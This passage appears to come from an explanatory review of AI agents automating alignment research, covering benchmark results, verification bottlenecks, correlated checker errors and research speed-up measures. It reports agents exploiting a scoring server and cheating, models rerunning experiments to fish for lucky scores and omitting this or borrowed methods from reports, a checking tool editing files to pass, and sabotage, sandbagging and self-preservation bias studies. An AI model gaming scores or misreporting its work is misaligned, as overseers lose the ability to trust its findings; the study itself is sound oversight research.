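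Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours across the agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code through a forum. To test an idea, an agent sent the student's answers to a server, which returned a PGR.

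The agents had advantages that the two numbers don't reflect. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, so they were in effect using the test to choose their methods. Some went further in ways the researchers had not foreseen. They exploited the scoring server, or found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that revealed the right answers without any weak-to-strong training.

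How well the agents' ideas worked in other domains is a better guide to what they achieved. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers applied two of the ideas from chat to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the method. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much worse for code.

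The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, where it gained 0.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production, but Wen and colleagues' account shows that this trial used a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97.

That method combines the teacher's opinion with the student's. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and on comparisons like this one it is right 60% of the time. The student, asked before any training, gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Together these give

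P(A) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

so the method trains the student mostly towards B, against the teacher's advice. On the production data, though, the untrained model barely preferred one reply to the other. If it had given A a 48% chance, the same sum would come to 0.58, and the teacher's choice would stand whether it was right or not. Wen and colleagues think that a better way of asking the model for its opinion might have helped.

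### A better score, and some understanding

The explanation of why the method failed on Sonnet 4 is more useful to other researchers than the 0.78, because it links the method's success to how strongly the untrained model prefers one answer, which they can measure beforehand. They could measure this preference in ten new models, predict where the method will work, and then test those predictions. Nobody has reported doing so, and the explanation came after the failure, so for now it is a promising hypothesis. The 0.97 shows only that a method exists that works on this pair of models, and probably on mathematics too.

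People could still follow what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the solutions than they would have needed to devise them. Most of the ideas were simple, and the agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered by removing them one at a time. But they did this because it helped them raise the score. Wen and colleagues expect that if researchers reward only results, agents will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and then "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". Hill-climbing means keeping any change that raises the score, without needing to understand why it works. As a remedy, the team suggests training agents to make their work legible to people.

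The experiment showed that the agents' instructions affected their results. When all nine agents began without any suggestion, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and ended with a PGR almost three times the human result. Giving them vague and different starting points, such as "use interpretability tools", raised the PGR to 0.97. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full training run.

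Anthropic concludes that large numbers of cheap experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This is plausible where a server can grade every idea within hours, and the company chose its problem for that reason. Most alignment problems can't be scored automatically.

### Ten known failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from a simplified problem to faults that users encounter. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten common failures in small open models, one at a time.

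Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They first surveyed the literature. An agent would then propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before it had any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the scores and build on each other's work.

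The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new training closes. If a model passes half of the tests to begin with, closing 82% of the gap brings it to 91%, and closing 26% brings it to 63%. Each failure had three to five sets of tests, and Chen and colleagues combined their shares, c, with a geometric mean:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two sets and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. A method therefore has to improve results on every set to score well. Methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions were disqualified, regardless of their score.

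| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
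| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
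| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These are the test scores the agents were trying to raise. For every failure, the model corrected with the leading method also outscored the original on tests the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues used those hidden tests to help choose which methods to examine further, so the cleanest evidence comes from Petri, which they did not use for that choice. The corrected models did better in Petri's conversations for almost every failure. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion weights.

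Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They offered 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents overtook the best human idea for roughly $130, not counting the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

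However, the people could not iterate. They submitted ideas for Chen and colleagues to implement, whereas the agents saw the score of every attempt and tried about 150 methods per failure. Choosing the best of so many also inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Anthropic's comparison on deception sets the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap over several runs, against the average of all the ideas from six researchers, which closed 20%. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as an argument for letting agents search and having people refine what they find, rather than as a direct comparison. A fair contest would give people the same scoring program and several days to use it.

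Most of what the agents found was already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains the model on its own answers from occasions when it did not give in. On power seeking, 95% used a family of methods that train a model to prefer one answer over another. The agents contributed by repeatedly adjusting these techniques until they worked on a particular model. For jailbreaks, they used interpretability, editing the pattern of activity that earlier researchers had found to govern refusals. These corrections relied on existing understanding of AI systems, and it is less clear that they added to it.

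Each short paper gives a reason why its method should work, but the method can raise the score for some other reason. If an agent writes that its training will teach a model to value the truth, and the model then gives in less often to users who are wrong, the model may have learned to value the truth or merely to disagree. Somebody would have to test it with users who are right to find out which. Chen and colleagues did learn a few more general things by varying the conditions. The choice of training objective mattered more than the choice of data, and improvements on a single set of tests did not carry over to others.

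Chen and colleagues also found that thirty groups of agents that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own. This conflicts somewhat with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped a great deal. The April suggestions were vague, though, and agents did worse when Wen and colleagues gave them specific ideas. The August agents also had a survey of the literature to start from. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but that was a single run.

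Some agents again tried to cheat. Another model read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%, none of which became a reported method. At that rate, a search of 160 attempts would include about four that cheated, and a search that keeps only the top-scoring attempt will favour any cheating that succeeds. The model that read the records may also have missed some cases, which is part of the wider problem of checking work that AI produces.

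### A weaker model corrects a stronger one

In the main experiment, a strong model corrected much smaller ones. Developers who want AI to help align future systems need weaker models to correct stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The difference in ability was small, as Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had received some training on good conduct but not most of what Anthropic gives its finished models.

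Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not invent new training methods. It had to reduce all ten failures together, without making any of them much worse or making the model refuse more harmless requests or get better at recognising tests. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. Opus 4.8 had closed 72% after Anthropic's full training.

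This result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, whereas the main experiment used Petri as an independent check. The 65% comes from the same kind of audit, so some of the improvement may be specific to Petri's conversations. A second audit, with scenarios that Sonnet 5 could not optimise against, would show how much. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but this overstates the saving because production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. The company also has not tested whether the gains last when a model goes through long further training on other tasks, as its own models do.

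The experiment shows developers that a few thousand well-chosen examples can remove much of this behaviour from a model of this kind. It doesn't show why the early version deceived or flattered people, or whether the examples changed what led it to do so. Developers could find out more by comparing the model's neurons before and after the training, as Shone and Dunlap did with the unlearning methods. If the training had only added a mechanism that suppresses the behaviour in situations like the tests, the comparison might reveal it.

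### Failures without a test

All ten failures had public tests before the agents began. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, and that a fault too minor to bother with in today's models could be dangerous in a more capable successor. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, so each measurement would also take days and an agent could not try 150 ideas. Many questions in alignment research have no agreed score, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating such work could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of safety.

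Auditing agents could supply some of the missing tests. Chen and colleagues propose a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which other agents could then use to correct the model. However, some behaviours would be missed at each step. If an auditor found 58% of hidden behaviours, the best rate on Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, and another agent wrote a valid test for 88% of those, as Anthropic's did in 2025, about half of the behaviours would reach the correction stage. Even if the agents then fully corrected the model on every test they had, the other half would remain.

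## When AI-produced findings can be trusted

For each failure in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents proposed about 150 training methods within two days and wrote a short paper on each. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) found that people needed 2.2 hours on average to check a piece of interpretability research against its code and data. At that pace, one person would need about eight working weeks to check the papers on a single failure.

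### Is checking the bottleneck?

The argument that human checking limits AI-assisted research has two premises: agents produce findings faster than people can check them, and an unchecked finding does not count as understanding. If both are true, understanding can grow only as fast as people check findings, however many agents a company runs.

Agents can certainly produce more findings than people can check, but people may still be able to check many of them, because checking a finding often takes much less work than discovering it. A security flaw in a program may take months to find, yet one successful attack confirms it. *Q* (2026), a note that compares rates of public discovery, reports that AI has sharply accelerated the discovery of such flaws and somewhat accelerated mathematics. It found no dramatic acceleration for optimisations, which people can usually check by measuring the improvement,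 so easy checking does not guarantee a speed-up.

People also spend time checking findings that turn out to be wrong. If a check takes c hours and a share q of the findings are right, each right finding costs c/q hours of checking. Agents save time only if this is less than d, the hours a person would need to make the discovery alone:

c/q < d

If a finding takes 2.2 hours to check and would take a person 40 hours to discover, agents save time as long as more than 5.5% of their findings are right. But this assumes the check is always correct. If 10 findings in 100 are right, and the check passes all the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, people will accept 10 right findings and 9 wrong ones.

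People can use a large set of similar findings without checking every one. If somebody draws 50 neuron descriptions at random from 100,000 and finds two wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 0.5% and 14%. People can then use the unchecked descriptions while allowing for that error rate. Sampling helps much less when the release of a model depends on a single explanation.

The argument also assumes that people have to do the checking. Programs and other agents can do some of it, though how much depends on the question.

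### Three classes of question

Some questions have answers that are easy to check, so agents can try many answers. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an auditor should find, and a program can score a new training method by the accuracy of the resulting model. The main danger is that agents raise the score in some unintended way. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of attempts.

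Other questions have no answer key, but their answers lead to testable predictions. An agent might conclude that a model gives in to mistaken users because it treats their confidence as evidence. If so, the model should give in less often when the same mistakes come from users who sound unsure. Anyone can write 200 such prompts and count how often the model gives in, without knowing how the agent reached its conclusion. A wrong explanation can still pass one test by luck, so the most useful predictions are those that rival explanations don't share.

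Some questions have no answer key and no prediction that anyone can safely test. One is whether a model would behave well if it had a real opportunity to take control of its developer's computers. The developer cannot safely offer that opportunity, and if it stages an imitation, the model may recognise the test. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real situation, and no program can score that judgement.

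Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly distinguishes "number-go-up" tasks, normal science, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experimental alignment work, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Their record in philosophy and futurism is much weaker. The question about taking control is awkward because it is factual, but people have to settle it by argument.

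### What people found when they checked

Even when a question has an answer key, an agent's own account of its work can be misleading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

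OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol devised a method that, on a generous reading, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower and part of it broke the rules. When Epoch left out that part and compared the methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that did not improve performance.

The models' reports made their research look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score, and their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or came from earlier work. Owen and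 Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

Nobody could have learned of the reruns from Sol's report. Retraining each method from scratch, a number of times fixed in advance, would have removed most of the benefit of luck and mainly required more computing, but it would not have shown where an idea came from. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it in its report. It had probably memorised SDPO, much as Claude had memorised the Mary-and-John circuit.

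In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that no program could score. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and that paper's authors reviewed the agent's result. One question was whether people can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments.

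The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, but they reasoned poorly from the results. For the alarm, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent supplied code to reproduce every result, but rerunning the experiments would not have revealed this fault, which was the paper's main one.

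Other AI systems noticed it. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. It was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

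Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. When the researchers repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model honestly reported a negative result, although it had inflated its results for Epoch. This may be because Epoch's task demanded a better score, while Kirgis and colleagues would accept a negative result. A model's honesty on one research task is therefore weak evidence of its honesty on another.

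The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that it thinks runaway self-improvement is probably not imminent, which could have affected how it designed and interpreted the study. The study was small because each review took days and required experts on the exact question. This supports the argument that checking is a bottleneck, at least for open-ended research.

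### Checking claims against code and data

Bai and colleagues tried to automate part of the experts' work. Their tool, MechEvalAgent, checks whether a study's evidence supports its claims and whether its code follows the plan. It then reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task. The researchers tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten attempts by agents to replicate known results, ten agent studies of open questions, and ten sets of code by human researchers.

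One agent tried to replicate the Mary-and-John study and reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But by its own calculation, the circuit it found kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, which means that the circuit on its own slightly preferred the wrong name. A circuit that fully explained the behaviour would keep about 100%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion.

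In a study of how a model completes acronyms, an agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The mistake happened to make its result look worse, and the human checker had not noticed it.

People found 87 faults in the 30 studies. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals live in an area, and the same formula gives a rough total for the faults:

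total ≈ (found by people × found by the tool) / found by both = (87 × 118) / 67 ≈ 153

Together, the people and the tool found 138 faults, so about 15 would remain undetected. The estimate assumes that every reported fault is real and that the tool is no more likely to miss the faults people miss than the ones they find. If people and the tool tend to miss the same faults, more than 15 remain.

The tool usually took less than 30 minutes to check an agent's study. It agreed with the human checkers more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it could not run the code, so much of its value came from rerunning the code. In early trials, it sometimes broke its instructions by editing the files it was checking to justify a pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access. The human results are not a firm standard either, because only one person checked each study and the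 checkers were among the paper's authors.

Most of the 20 faults that only people found required interpretation to detect. In a study of how models handle several languages, for example, an agent reported a neuron's average effect across the whole task as +0.13, but the number came from translation alone. MechEvalAgent can greatly reduce the time people spend on reruns, which leaves them more time to look for faults of this kind.

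### When human judgement is the only check

Some findings can't be checked by experiment because the experiment would be too dangerous to run. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automation is riskiest where people have to rely on judgement, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They imagine agents producing the research behind an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely a new model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

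They argue that agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10. Reviewers catch half of the total. If training then removes the mistakes they caught, 10 obvious and 90 subtle ones remain, and at the same rates reviewers will catch only 18 of these 100. The research now has fewer mistakes, but a review that finds none is weaker evidence that the research is right.

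Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Large volumes of research put reviewers under pressure to hurry, and future agents may use arguments that no person can follow.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. If ten studies would each miss a scheming model a quarter of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a million cases. Someone who began with even odds and saw ten reassuring results could then put the chance of scheming at about one in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten would miss the scheming if it were. The same results would then leave the chance of scheming at about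 one in eleven. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and people may not know which ones.

In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues fear that a mistaken safety assessment might be corrected only after the developer has released a dangerous model.

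Kirgis and colleagues have not measured how much harder AI errors are to catch, and review of human research is also unreliable. They cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. People also write papers to persuade reviewers. The exaggerated reports from InnovationEval show that agents can make weak work look convincing, but people did find those errors. The case that AI adds risk therefore rests mainly on the effects of training and on shared assumptions, and researchers can study both.

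Bowkis and colleagues propose doing this with questions that experts can answer but non-experts cannot. The non-experts would try various methods of supervising agents, and the experts' answers would show which methods worked. An agent could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies. These studies would be scored on how well another agent could predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone.

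Another proposal is to break a difficult judgement into easier ones, which helps only if people have asked the right question. In an online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, a commenter recalled aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot followed its specification. Engineers who checked the autopilot against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

### Checkers that share each other's mistakes

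When one language model judges another's answers, it tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

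both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two checkers each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 9% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 16.6%. Gorbett and colleagues found that average correlation for pairs from the same model family, using one method of reading the models' activations. Replacing one checker with an equally accurate one from another family, at the measured correlation of 0.26, lowers the share only to 14.5%. Halving one checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it from 16.6% to 10.4%.

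The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. Both checkers in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A developer choosing a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

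Adding more checkers brings little improvement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.38. Such a panel carries as much independent information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.38) ≈ 2.2

judges with unrelated errors, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. On all three sets of questions, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. The problem may also grow as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

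Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two checkers about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether 61 is greater than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. In interpretability, the claims could be that switching off an attention head lowers the model's preference for "Mary" and that it does not. But if both checkers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses their shared error.

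Errors shared by the model that produced a finding and the model that checks it matter less when the checker runs an experiment. Both may wrongly believe that a circuit explains a behaviour, but an experiment can show that it doesn't, whichever model runs it. They could still make the same mistake in choosing what to test. People's time is therefore best spent choosing the tests and checking a sample of the AI's verdicts against answers they have established themselves.

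### Research by a model on its own kind

A model that studies its successors or copies of itself might slant the findings. If its research could lead its developer to retrain or replace models like it, a tendency to preserve itself could influence which results it reports. Even without that tendency, a model that has learned to describe itself as safe and helpful may interpret ambiguous evidence about similar models too generously.

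*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tests whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company sabotages safety research. Some tasks aim to reduce self-preservation in models, and some include a threat to replace the assistant. Other versions remove the threat, or keep it but swap the safety research for ordinary research, such as making a model better at mathematics. Comparing the versions shows whether the research subject or the threat changes the assistant's behavior. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covertly underperforming.

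Researchers could test for a milder bias by giving an agent the same transcripts labelled with different models' names. If it judges the conduct more leniently under its own name than under a competitor's, its findings about itself need correcting. Removing the names may not prevent favouritism, because models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle clues in the text.

Both AI agents and human researchers can have motives to favour certain findings. People who work for an AI company, for example, benefit from favourable findings about its models. Other scientists can repeat a human researcher's experiment without knowing those motives, and they can do the same with an AI agent's experiment if its code and data are available. Motives matter most when nobody can repeat the decisive experiment, as with the question of whether a model would take a real opportunity to seize control. On such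 questions, a developer should not treat a model's favourable judgement of its own successor as independent evidence.

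## How to measure whether research has sped up

Research on AI systems has sped up if people settle more questions about those systems each year than before, by the same standard of proof. Settled questions are hard to count, so AI companies mostly publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much code their researchers write. Those figures can rise a lot even if people settle questions no faster.

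### From code to answers

It helps to distinguish four quantities. *Activity* is how much code people and agents write, how many experiments they run and how many hours the agents operate. *Task speed* is how quickly someone completes a particular task. *Uplift* is how much more a researcher gets done with AI help than they would without it. The *settling rate* is how many questions a company or field answers per year, counting only answers that people can check and rely on.

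Activity can rise while tasks take longer. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which developers could use AI on some programming tasks but not on others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. Those tasks also took 19% longer. A similar gap appears in data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. According to O'Reilly, test runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main branch, the version of the code that teams release, fell by 7%.

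Faster tasks don't guarantee much uplift, because AI also changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week running experiments and 20 hours interpreting them. With an agent, the experiments take 10 hours, so the old week's work takes 30 hours and uplift on the old tasks is 40/30, or about 1.3. The researcher spends the spare 10 hours having the agent build dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without the agent, the new week's work would have taken 140 hours, so uplift on the new tasks is 140/40, or 3.5. But if the dashboards help the project only as much as 16 hours of the old work would have, the week's value rises from 40 to 56 hours of the old work, an uplift of 1.4.

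Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened without AI, so Claude did not save the company four years.

Even if AI helps every researcher produce explanations faster, the number of questions settled each month may barely rise unless checking speeds up too. If a group of ten researchers goes from ten explanations a month to twenty, but their colleagues can check only twelve, the number of settled questions rises by at most a fifth.

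### How the slow steps limit the rest

Suppose a study takes 100 hours, with 70 spent writing code and running experiments and 30 spent choosing the question, interpreting the results and checking them. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, that work takes 7 hours. The other 30 hours don't change, so the whole study takes 37 hours and is 100/37, or about 2.7, times faster.

To get the general formula, call the original time 1. Let p be the share of it that gets faster, and s the factor by which it does. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part takes p/s, so

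speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With very fast agents, p/s is negligible and the speedup approaches the earlier limit of 1/(1 − p), or about 3.3 for p = 0.7. This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. The part of the work that sets the limit is called the bottleneck.

In the example, the unchanged steps now take up 30 of the 37 hours. Doubling the agents' speed would raise the speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.0, while cutting the unchanged steps to 20 hours would raise it to 3.7.

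These figures describe one study from start to finish. A person who works on a second study while an agent is busy with the first spends 30 hours on each, and can complete 3.3 times as many as before. Working in parallel therefore helps a team reach the limit sooner but doesn't let it exceed the limit.

As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change. When it ran this automated review on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

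Computing power can also limit how fast research goes. An experiment that takes two days to run on the available chips will take two days whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, because it could reach 100% without any speedup if Claude wrote code at the same pace as the engineers it replaced.

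Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines regardless of quality.

Kwa tried to work out what eight times the code implies for uplift. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project still needed the same amount of code, then even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so only double the code. An eightfold rise means that Anthropic's staff must be using more code per project. Kwa therefore used a standard economic model in which code can partly stand in for other work:

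output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half, and researchers produce eight times as much code but do the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The estimated increase in output depends on the inputs. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from METR's early trial, eight times the code gives only 4.4 times as much useful code, and output grows by a factor of 2.1. If coding took only 30% of a researcher's time, eight times the code would raise output by a factor of 1.9. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun, or because a tool of little value now takes almost no effort to make. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

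In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. It asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra tasks like the dashboards, but METR suspects that people answering such questions count those tasks all the same. Anthropic itself expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

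To measure task speed, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program had, so real training has not become 52 times faster.

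Anthropic also tested judgement, which is more likely to be a bottleneck. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the company's best model five months earlier.

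Anthropic chose moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn, which made it easier than usual for the models to suggest a better next move. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview does better 64% of the time after a wrong turn and 20% of the time otherwise, it would have the better suggestion in more than half of all cases only if researchers took a wrong turn more than two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because every model faced the same moments.

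OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured running time. The 3.1 agent-workdays add 3.1 workdays of output if an agent works as fast as a researcher, but about 0.4 if it takes eight hours to do what a researcher does in one.

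OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company notes that it had far more computing power by then, which could account for part of the increase.

OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successfully completed agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If someone spends a total of one hour steering an agent through a task that would take a person six hours, the agent cuts the human time needed by at most a factor of six.

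Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. That measure may understate the agents' role in planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It does not expect the overall pace of research to increase as much as its activity figures.

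Researchers post fewer requests for technical support in OpenAI's help channels than they used to, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments won't run. This is a modest sign of a real improvement, because waiting for a colleague to fix something delays the whole study, and agents that remove the wait probably shorten the study.

Anthropic's figures for how much AI speeds up its work are smaller for measures closer to results. Its engineers merged eight times as much code, and its researchers thought their output had quadrupled. But Kwa notes that in April 2026 the company put AI's effect on its overall progress "well short of" a doubling. These figures can all be right, because overall progress depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa cites an estimate that a 2.8-fold uplift for researchers speeds up AI development only about 1.8-fold when computing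 power stays the same.

### What trials found about developers' own estimates

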